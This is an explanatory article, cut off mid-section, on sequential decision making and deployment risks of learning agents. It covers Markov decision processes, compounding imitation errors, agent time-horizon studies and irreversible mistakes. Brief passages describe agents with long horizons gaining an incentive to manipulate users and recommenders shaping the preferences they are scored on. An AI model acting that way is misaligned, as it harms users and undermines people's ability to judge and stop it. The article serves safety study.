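# Sequential decision making and the risks of deploying learning agents

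## How a sequence of decisions differs from a single prediction

Sequential decision making is the study of problems in which a person or machine chooses an action, sees what follows, and chooses again, with each choice affecting the situation in which the next is made. Examples include driving, adjusting a patient's medication from week to week, running a power grid, and picking the next video for the same viewer every evening. The subject is relevant to AI safety because more and more AI systems act repeatedly on people and equipment that their own earlier actions have affected.

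In this field, an agent is a system that chooses actions, observes what follows and chooses again. As Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby point out in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the word means only that the human designer is one step removed from the choice of action. It does not imply awareness or responsibility. A learning agent is one that learned its behaviour instead of following rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

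### Prediction, bandits and Markov decision processes

In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley used records of births and deaths in Breslau to make a table of how many people were alive at each age. From it he could estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and so calculate a fair price for a life annuity, which pays its buyer a fixed sum every year until death. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with this table because Halley needed only patterns in past observations, not a theory of why people die. His estimates also presumably had no effect on how long anyone in Breslau lived, which is the feature that matters for the rest of this section.

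Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, works in the same way. A developer trains the system to produce the right answer by giving it many examples with the answer attached, then measures how often it is right on examples it has not seen. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes such systems as treating decisions "independently and one at a time". A one-shot prediction, then, is an output that people judge on its own and assume has no effect on later inputs.

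The next setting, the bandit problem, is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different unknown rates. She has to use some pulls to find out which machine is best (exploration) and would like to use the rest on that machine. An advertising system faces much the same problem when it picks one of several advertisements for each visitor and learns from the clicks. Here the system does act, and its action earns a reward. But the bandit model assumes that the choice has no effect on which case arrives next, so the advertisement shown to one visitor doesn't change who the next visitor is.

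A Markov decision process drops that assumption. It has four parts, which Nashed and his co-authors illustrate with a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the current price of power and each neighbourhood's demand. The actions are what the agent can do, which here means raising or lowering the price or cutting off a neighbourhood. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function scores each step, and the plant's score is lower when there are outages, excessive prices or wasted power. Raising the price today changes the demand the plant faces tomorrow, so no one can judge the price on today's result alone.

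The name "Markov" refers to the requirement that the present state contain all the relevant history. This requirement is hard to satisfy, and designers can fall short of it without noticing. If a video service records what a viewer watched but not how tired of the service she has become, its state omits something that will affect her next visit.

Many real problems have no sequential structure worth modelling, and developers can test for it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the test built into Horizon, a platform that Facebook used to train systems for its own products. The platform fits a statistical model to past records. If nothing in the recorded state helps to predict the next state, an ordinary predictive score is enough. If no part of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem is a bandit problem. Deciding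 whether to send someone a notification qualified as sequential, since much of the value or annoyance arrives long after the notification is sent.

### Policies, returns and the Bellman equation

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. Comparing two policies requires a measure of the whole sequence. This measure is the return, the sum of the rewards over all the steps. The horizon is the number of future steps that count in that sum. It may be finite, as when there is a deadline, or infinite.

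With an infinite horizon, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so designers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step from now, 0.81 if it comes in two steps, and about 0.35 if it comes in ten. The discount keeps the total finite and expresses how much the designer cares about later rewards compared with present ones.

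The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect from it if it acts as well as possible from there on. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ an action, $R(s,a)$ the immediate reward, $s'$ a possible next state and $T(s,a,s')$ the probability of reaching it. Each action's total is the reward it earns now plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of the present state is the largest of these totals. An agent that knows the rewards and probabilities can calculate its policy in advance, which is called planning. Otherwise it has to estimate them, or the values themselves, from experience.

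In a bandit problem, the action has no influence on the next state, so the second term of the equation is the same for every action and the agent can choose the action with the largest immediate reward. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 leads to the same choice, but with less justification, because the agent's actions may still have later consequences that the designer has made it ignore.

### An example: restrain or push

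Suppose an online service deals with the same user repeatedly. At each step it can hold back, which earns a reward of 2 and keeps the user engaged, or push with more alerts and more urgent offers, which earns a reward of 3 but wears the user out permanently. After that, the service earns a reward of 1 per step whatever it does.

A system that scores each action by its immediate reward picks push, since 3 is more than 2. Counting later rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 reverses the choice. A worn-out user yields 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so pushing now is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Restraining at every step is worth 2 / 0.1 = 20. Restraining for a while and then pushing is also worse than always restraining, because whenever the service pushes, it replaces a future worth 20 with one worth 12.

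The answer depends on how far ahead the designer tells the system to look:

| Discount factor | Restrain every time | Push now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 102 |

The two policies tie at 0.5, and the better choice changes there. A deadline can also change the choice. If the service knows the user will leave after ten steps, and it does not discount, its best plan is to restrain nine times and push on the tenth, for a total of 21. Even a far-sighted agent has a reason to push when no later rewards count towards its total.

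The one-shot score was correct. Pushing does earn 3 and restraining does earn 2, so a test of predictive accuracy would not reveal a fault in the system. The mistake was to ask which action earns more in one step instead of which earns more over the whole sequence. A short trial would not have helped either, because pushing leads by 3 to 2 after one step, the totals are level at 4 after two, and restraining moves ahead only at the third step, by 6 to 5.

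These numbers are invented, but the pattern appears in richer models too. Rawat simulated a fishery in which the fish stock grows back at a rate that depends on how many fish are left. One agent maximised each period's profit and ignored the stock. It caught 50% more than the stock could sustain and emptied the fishery within about fifteen steps. Until then it earned more than the best possible policy, but for the rest of the 500 steps it earned about a sixth as much per step.

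Rawat reports the results as regret, the amount by which an agent's total reward fell short of a reference policy's, in this case the best policy's. The short-sighted agent had a regret of about 753. A cautious rule that always took the same small catch and learned nothing had about 447. Two agents that estimated how the stock grows and then planned ahead had about 14 and 15. The collapse here therefore can't be blamed on learning as such, though those two agents knew the correct form of the growth equation in advance, which is rare in real deployments.

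*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, argues that designers should not always choose a long horizon. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to brake hard just before every stop sign. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a junction miles ahead, frustrating the drivers behind it. When people are part of the environment, a longer horizon lets an agent take a user's weariness into account, but it also gives the agent an incentive to influence the user over time if doing so raises later rewards.

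### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and his co-authors distinguish three of the meanings that "feedback" can have in this field. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a Center for Human-Compatible AI blog post on the same work, explains all three with a thermostat.

Control feedback is the loop in which an action changes the situation and the new situation affects the next action. A thermostat reads the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, the room warms or cools, and the next reading reflects the change. The rule stays the same throughout, and an engineer may well have written it by hand. This loop is often useful. For example, it lets the thermostat cope with a cold snap that nobody foresaw.

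In behavioural feedback, the results of a system's past decisions change the rule it uses to make new ones. For example, a "smart" thermostat might use its past readings to adopt a more aggressive heating scheme for the winter. Those readings result from how it heated the house before, and the new scheme will produce the data for the next revision. When such a system goes wrong, it can be hard to find out why, because the current settings, the stored data and the house have all affected one another.

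Exogenous feedback arises outside the problem as the designer specified it. With a thermostat, for example, the people in the house dress differently because the rooms are warmer, other appliances draw more electricity, and these changes eventually affect the temperature that the thermostat measures. The reward function has no term for these changes. Similarly, a news recommender that optimises for clicks can lead editors to start writing clickbait headlines.

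The kind of feedback depends partly on what the designer includes in the model. In the restrain-or-push example, the user's fatigue is control feedback if the service tracks engagement. If the service records only clicks, the fatigue is outside the model and will show up as an unexplained decline in clicks.

Gilbert and colleagues also argue that many systems make sequential decisions even though their designers never thought of them as agents. Suppose a video site trains an ordinary predictor of clicks, uses it to choose what to show, and retrains it on fresh data. At first, a celebrity's face in the thumbnail is a good sign that people will click. Once the site promotes such videos, makers of poor videos add the face too, and it stops being a good sign. The site retrains, and the makers adapt again. Each round of training is standard supervised learning, but the company and its model together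 now choose what to show, observe the results and choose again. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". A field of theory called performative prediction studies how predictions can change the outcomes they predict.

A retrained predictor's recommendations still have effects over time, because users tire of what they are shown and video makers respond to what is recommended. A method that assumes these effects away leaves the site's staff to notice and handle them, typically with rules of thumb, such as adding variety so that recommendations do not become repetitive. Calling the predictor a sequential system is still arguably an exaggeration. As the white paper notes, a click predictor or a bandit does not look ahead, so it cannot plan to manipulate anyone over a long period, and in that respect the simpler design is safer.

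### When the learning happens

Learning agents also differ in whether they go on learning after release, and discussions of risk often pass over this.

An agent frozen at release keeps the policy it had when it was deployed. Whittlestone and her co-authors give the example of a robotic arm that has learned to pick up one type of object in one place on a factory line. If the object or the place changes, the arm will most likely fail to adapt. A frozen agent still takes a sequence of actions and changes its surroundings, but it cannot learn from the results.

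An agent updated at intervals runs on a fixed policy for a time, and then its developers retrain it on the data from that period. For example, Facebook used a notification system for a fraction of its users and retrained it every day on the data it had generated. Updating at intervals gives people time to inspect each new policy before it goes live.

An agent that learns while in use has no such gap, because it keeps revising its policy. It may also have to explore, which means trying actions to learn what they do. In the restrain-or-push case, it can learn what pushing does to users only by pushing some of them. Whittlestone and colleagues worry that such agents may change faster than people can track, and in 2021 they thought that most high-impact applications would need some ability to learn while in use.

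In the language-model agents of 2026, a large language model, which is a network trained on huge quantities of text, decides on steps such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most such agents run on frozen models, whose weights stay fixed, because continually changing the weights is costly and complicated. The paper introduces a method for frozen models and doesn't count how many agents use them, but its claim fits the rest of the recent literature. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), for example, treats how best to combine weight updates with stored context after deployment as an open research question.

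Many agents can keep learning after their weights are frozen, however, by writing notes to an external memory and reading them back later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in these agents as an update to the weights, to the stored information around the model, or to both. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored verdicts on its past work together with corrections. Running on Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection. Across the study, such agents solved 22 of 84 tasks that they had previously failed. The stored experience also helped when the researchers gave it to a different model, so a wrong lesson would presumably transfer just as easily.

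The typical language-model agent of 2026 has frozen weights, but it still learns while in use if it has a lasting memory. In its third month of use, it may behave differently from the agent that passed the tests, even though every weight is the same. Formally, the memory can be treated as part of the state, in which case the policy never changes, or as part of the policy, which then changes with every note. The choice makes little practical difference to anyone who has to vouch for the system, since its behavior may change either way.

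### Wiener's warning and four claims

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised concerns about learning machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He discussed programs that played checkers, paused from time to time to adjust their strategy based on past games, and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried mostly that a machine may work so quickly that its owners understand what it is doing only after it has finished, so they do not know when to switch it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. When a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", Wiener wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

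Several different worries sit together in that warning. It helps to pull them apart, since each could be true while the others are false.

One difference is that errors can carry forward from one decision to the next. A mistake at an early step can put the agent in a situation it handles less well, where it makes further mistakes. Some systems, such as thermostats, correct their own errors, so the risk depends on whether a given system does the same.

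Another claim is that some errors cannot be undone. The worn-out user, for example, never comes back, however good the policy becomes later. But many losses are small or recoverable, and Rawat lists bounded and reversible mistakes among the conditions that successful commercial deployments tend to share. How much the claim matters therefore depends on how often agents work where mistakes are not bounded and reversible, and on whether anyone can tell beforehand.

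Systems may also influence the things people judge them by. A recommender that changes what its viewers like will score well on giving them what they like. This can happen whether or not the system plans, and the two cases call for different remedies.

A test of a one-shot predictor uses cases much like those the predictor will handle in use. But a policy helps determine which situations arise, so records collected under the old policy may contain few of the situations the new one will create. In the pushing example, a longer trial would have exposed the problem by the third step. The fishery took about fifteen steps to collapse, and until then the agent that was destroying it had the better earnings record.

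## Proofs about errors that accumulate

Most of the mathematics about errors that accumulate comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a driver takes a car around a track many times while a computer records the camera images and the angle of the steering wheel. A developer then trains a model to predict the angle from the image. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and it is ordinary supervised learning. The trained model, called a policy, never receives a reward and does not change after training.

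The recordings contain only the states that the expert reached. If she never let the car drift to the edge of the road, they include no images from the edge and no examples of steering back. A model that copies her almost perfectly in the middle of the road will still drift occasionally, and its camera images will then be unlike its training data. The model is more likely to make a mistake there, and that mistake may take the car further from the states in the recordings.

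### From one mistake to a lost run

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on how much these errors can accumulate. Let $e$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2e$. With $T$ unrelated predictions, each wrong with probability $e$, the expected number of mistakes would be only $Te$.

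The argument is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until the learner makes a mistake, it meets the same states as the expert would, so the chance that it makes any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $Te$. After a mistake, it can lose at most $T$ over the remaining steps. The expected loss is therefore at most the product of the two, $T^2e$.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the sum for a learner that never gets back on track. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, and it then loses that step and all the later ones:

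$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

For an error rate of 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Each mistake costs one step | Every step after a first mistake is lost | Upper bound, $T^2e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected loss by 10 if each mistake affects only its own step, and by about 90 if it also spoils every later step. In the second case, the average doesn't show how uneven the outcomes are. About 90.5% of 100-step runs contain no mistake, and the other 9.5% lose 51 steps on average. A test of ten runs could easily include no mistakes.

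The quadratic growth in the bound can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from 2006 in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use the model relies on its own last answer. With an error rate of 0.001 in training and a sequence of 100 items, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, close to the figure for a learner that never recovers.

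### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

One remedy is to ask the expert about the states that the learner reaches but she never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a policy on the expert's own runs, as in behaviour cloning. Then the learner acts, and the expert says what she would have done in each state it reached. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best on a validation test. In the driving example, when the learner drifts to the edge of the road, the expert says how to steer back, which the original data did not show.

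How much this helps depends on how much a single mistake can add to the total cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action by the learner can add if the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's extra cost is at most $uTe'$, where $e'$ is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this guarantee, given enough rounds of training.

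Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the same quantity the recoverability parameter and define it in terms of reward:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\left[\,Q_t(s,a_E) - Q_t(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and letting the expert choose every later action. The action the expert would have taken is $a_E$. The parameter is small when the expert can undo any single mistake within a few steps.

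With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 0.1 if a mistake loses 1 unit of reward, and 0.5 if the expert needs five steps to recover. If a mistake loses 1 unit on each of the 100 steps, the bound is 10, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's. The restrain-or-push service is close to that extreme. Over 100 steps without discounting, always restraining earns 200. Pushing once at the start earns 3, followed by 99 steps at 1 each, even if the best possible policy takes over afterwards. One mistake therefore loses 98, and the loss grows with the length of the run. Errors that allow no recovery need separate treatment, because even a perfect teacher can't correct them afterwards.

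DAgger also has practical drawbacks that the bound does not account for. The expert has to be available throughout training, and an unfinished policy has to act to reveal where it goes wrong. This was harmless in the video games on which Ross and colleagues tested the method, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., but it would not be on a public road. The error rate $e'$ may also be higher than $e$, since the states a learner reaches by accident can be harder than the ones an expert chooses.

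### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

A developer usually starts with a number of recorded runs rather than a known error rate, and wants to know how well a policy trained on them will perform. Theorists have revised the older results more on this question than on any other.

Rajaraman and colleagues noticed a gap in the 2010 argument. The example that Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight assumes that the learner errs at a fixed rate, but behaviour cloning would copy the expert in that example perfectly after a single demonstration. So the example left open whether a better method could avoid the quadratic growth in general.

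Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. With $|S|$ possible states and $n$ demonstrations, there is always some problem in which the learner's expected loss is at least on the order of $|S|T^2/n$. In states missing from the data, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess. The bound holds even if the learner can question the expert during training, as DAgger does. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which is also quadratic when the loss from one mistake grows with $T$. If the learner knows the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each state) and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose loss grows no faster than $T^{1.5}$.

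Foster and colleagues reached a more favourable result by changing how the learner is scored in training and what it is allowed to learn. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Developers train language models with the same loss. If the expert is deterministic, which means that she always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is at most on the order of

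$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from.

If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$. Whether the loss is linear or quadratic in $T$ then depends on whether the learner shares parameters, meaning that it uses one set of numbers at every step, as a neural network normally does. If it does, the number of policies need not grow with the length of the run, and the loss is linear. If it has a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to $T$, so the loss is quadratic again. The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues doesn't contradict the linear result, because their worst case allows the right action in a given state to differ from one step to the next.

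The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. The bound therefore doesn't gain an extra factor of $T$ when the learner takes over from the expert. With logarithmic loss, the developer can bound this chance directly from the number of demonstrations.

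The earlier arithmetic still holds. A policy known only to err once in a thousand steps on the expert's states can still lose about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task. The newer result concerns how much data it takes to make errors rare enough. Doubling the length of the task may require twice as many demonstrations to keep the total loss the same, whereas the older analysis required four times as many.

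It also depends on conditions that a deployment may not meet. The set of possible policies has to contain the expert's own, which is hard to guarantee if she reacts to something the system's sensors miss. And if the expert varies her actions at random, the number of demonstrations needed is quadratic again in the worst case, even with shared parameters.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The imitators did no worse on longer runs, once total reward was rescaled to be comparable across lengths. Length also made little difference in simplified tests on generating text, though those results were less clear-cut. The researchers still expect that asking the expert during training often helps in practice, and they consider existing theory too coarse to explain when.

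### When actions are continuous

The linear result assumes that a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. This is possible when the action is a chess move or a word, but not when it is a steering angle, because the learner's angle will almost always be slightly off.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that these small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is eventually much faster than quadratic growth. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 13.8 after 100 steps.

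The result is surprising because it covers stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly if nobody interferes. The proof uses two such systems, each with an expert who keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to identify which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well on the recorded data must therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

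In a simulation of a difficult system of this kind, every learned policy eventually did worse than acting randomly or not acting at all. Behaviour cloning with a standard network suffered badly from compounding errors. Two techniques popular in robotics reduced the problem. Action chunking commits to several actions before observing the system again, and diffusion policies produce an action by gradually refining random noise.

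The exponential result applies to imitators that are smooth and deterministic, or that add the same random noise in every state. More complex policies can avoid exponential growth in the cases studied. So can plain behaviour cloning, if the expert keeps the system steady and her demonstrations vary enough to cover the states around her usual path. But if the system may be unstable by nature, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task. The proof therefore shows that errors can grow exponentially in some systems, and a developer has to find out whether hers is one of them.

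### The constant-error model

A simpler calculation often appears in arguments about AI agents. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. It completes half of its tasks when $p^t = 0.5$, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
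|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

People draw opposite lessons from this formula. Some are pessimistic because an agent that gets 99% of steps right, which would be an excellent score on most tests, fails more often than not on a 70-step task. Others are optimistic because going from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. They argue that progress can seem to stall on short tests while agents become able to do far longer tasks.

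Both are right about the arithmetic, and the last column matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy. An agent that can complete 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 if the task must be completed with 99% reliability. The optimist's tenfold gain also holds at 99% reliability, but from a much lower base.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. It then has about an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69, even though its initial choices are no better. An agent that becomes more error-prone after a mistake will do worse on long tasks than a test of its first few steps suggests. Experiments that measure the error rates of language models can help show which of these happens.

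### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-error model to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared success rates with how long each task takes a human. METR's "time horizon" is how long a human takes to do the tasks that an agent completes at a given rate, usually 50%. It measures ability and is different from the horizon of a return.

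Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. For an 80% chance of success, a task would have to be about a third as long as the 50% time horizon. It would have to be about a seventh as long for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

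The resulting curves fitted the data about as well as METR's own, using one adjustable number instead of two. Ord had not run a formal comparison, and he presented the model as roughly true at best. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

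Ord's model predicts that 80% time horizons are about three times shorter than 50% time horizons. Kwa and colleagues at METR had already found that they were four to six times shorter, which is one sign that the model was too simple.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after seeing another analyst fit a more flexible curve to the data. If $h$ is the 50% time horizon, that curve can be written

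$$\text{success rate} = 0.5^{(t/h)^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Compared with the half-life model, $k = 0.6$ predicts more success on tasks longer than the agent's 50% time horizon and less on shorter ones. An agent succeeds on about 35% of tasks twice as long as that horizon, instead of 25%, but for 99% reliability the task has to be about 1,160 times shorter than the horizon, instead of 69 times. The type of curve METR uses fitted slightly better and gave 99% time horizons about twenty times longer, so Ord called the 99% figures deeply uncertain.

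The curve could also fall because hard tasks tend to fail early, even if agents do not become safer as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk on the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average risk among the tasks still running is about 2.2%, although the risk within each task never changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot rule it out, however precise the data. Under the same model, they cannot even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

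Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding at it twice is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls as the agent works, the equally hard single task is at least twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is at most twice as long. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the equally hard task was clearly less than twice as long, which points to a rising rate.

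That finding is weaker than the proof. In the newer release, it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion times came from timed attempts. Runs of the same task may also share faults in the test setup, which would make the rate appear to rise when it does not. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and that he checked the results himself.

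Even a solid result would have two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a task, as in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, or a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs to complete it. METR's data contain no task at more than one length, so they cannot separate these explanations. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task, stopping at different points, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

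## Proofs about errors that cannot be undone

The theorems about imitation cover both mistakes that can be repaired, such as drifting to the edge of the road, and mistakes that can't, such as driving off a cliff, because their bounds get worse as a single mistake becomes harder to repair. Most theorems about learning by trial and error assume that an agent can make up for any mistake by doing well later, so they don't hold when it can't.

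### Regret and the chance to recover

These theorems usually put an upper bound on an agent's regret, which is normally the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. The total covers every step of learning, so an agent that ends up with an excellent policy still has regret from what it lost while learning.

The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. If total regret equals $\sqrt{T}$, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Theorists call a method with sublinear regret a no-regret algorithm, although its total regret may grow without limit.

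*A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) lists bounds of this type for several kinds of Markov decision process. Some apply to agents that work in episodes of fixed length and return to a starting state after each one. Others apply to a single unbroken run, but only in processes that are at least "weakly communicating", which roughly means that the agent can always get back to the states that matter for its long-run reward.

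Resets limit the damage from a mistake to one episode. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which introduces tests for agents that learn without resets, argues that such agents inevitably end up in a state they cannot leave unless they can avoid every irreversible hazard. This is true if the risk per step stays above some fixed level, but not if it falls fast enough. An agent whose risk is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on has an even chance of surviving forever. If the risks are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its chance of surviving $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. So an agent without resets may steadily become safer and still not improve fast enough to avoid eventually getting stuck.

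Even with resets, finding out which actions are safe can take many failed attempts. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) constructs a problem in which only one opening action is valid and any other ends the episode with no reward. A failed attempt rules out only the action tried. With ten actions, an agent that tries them in random order fails an average of 4.5 episodes before it finds the valid one.

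### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show what happens without any such assumption. An agent has to choose between two actions. One leads to a state called Heaven, where the reward is always high, and the other leads to a state called Hell, where it is always low. The agent cannot leave either state, and it has no way to learn beforehand which action leads to which.

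No learning method can do well in both worlds, because the agent learns which action was right only after making a choice it cannot undo. A method that favours the first action fails in the world where that action leads to Hell, and one that tosses a coin goes to Hell half the time. With a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the wrong choice produces a regret of $T-1$, so the coin toss has an expected regret of about $T/2$. The average regret per step therefore stays near one half however long the run lasts.

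If the environment resets after each episode, the problem is trivial, because the agent visits Hell at most once and chooses correctly in every later episode. Some theorists avoid the problem by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because no action available there would earn more. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

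In practice, an engineer usually knows something about which actions are dangerous. A car's designers do not need an experiment to learn what happens when it drives off a bridge. But the example shows that an agent must get this knowledge from what people build in beforehand or from someone it can ask, rather than from its own trials.

### Why a low average risk is not enough

When a single catastrophic error cannot be undone, average performance is a poor measure of safety. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe at each step acts safely 99.9% of the time, but its chance of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

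| Risk per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk under 1% over 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. The calculation is the same as in the constant-error model, except that nobody can rerun the task after a failure. It applies equally to frozen agents and agents that learn while in use.

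Sublinear regret does not rule out catastrophe. Suppose an agent's risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 at each step of a 10,000-step run, and 1 in 1,000 at each step of a million-step run. The average risk per step falls as the run gets longer, as a no-regret guarantee requires. But the risks add up to 100 in the shorter run and 1,000 in the longer one, so a catastrophe is practically certain in both.

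### Learning with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the usual sum of rewards with a product. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through the whole run is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

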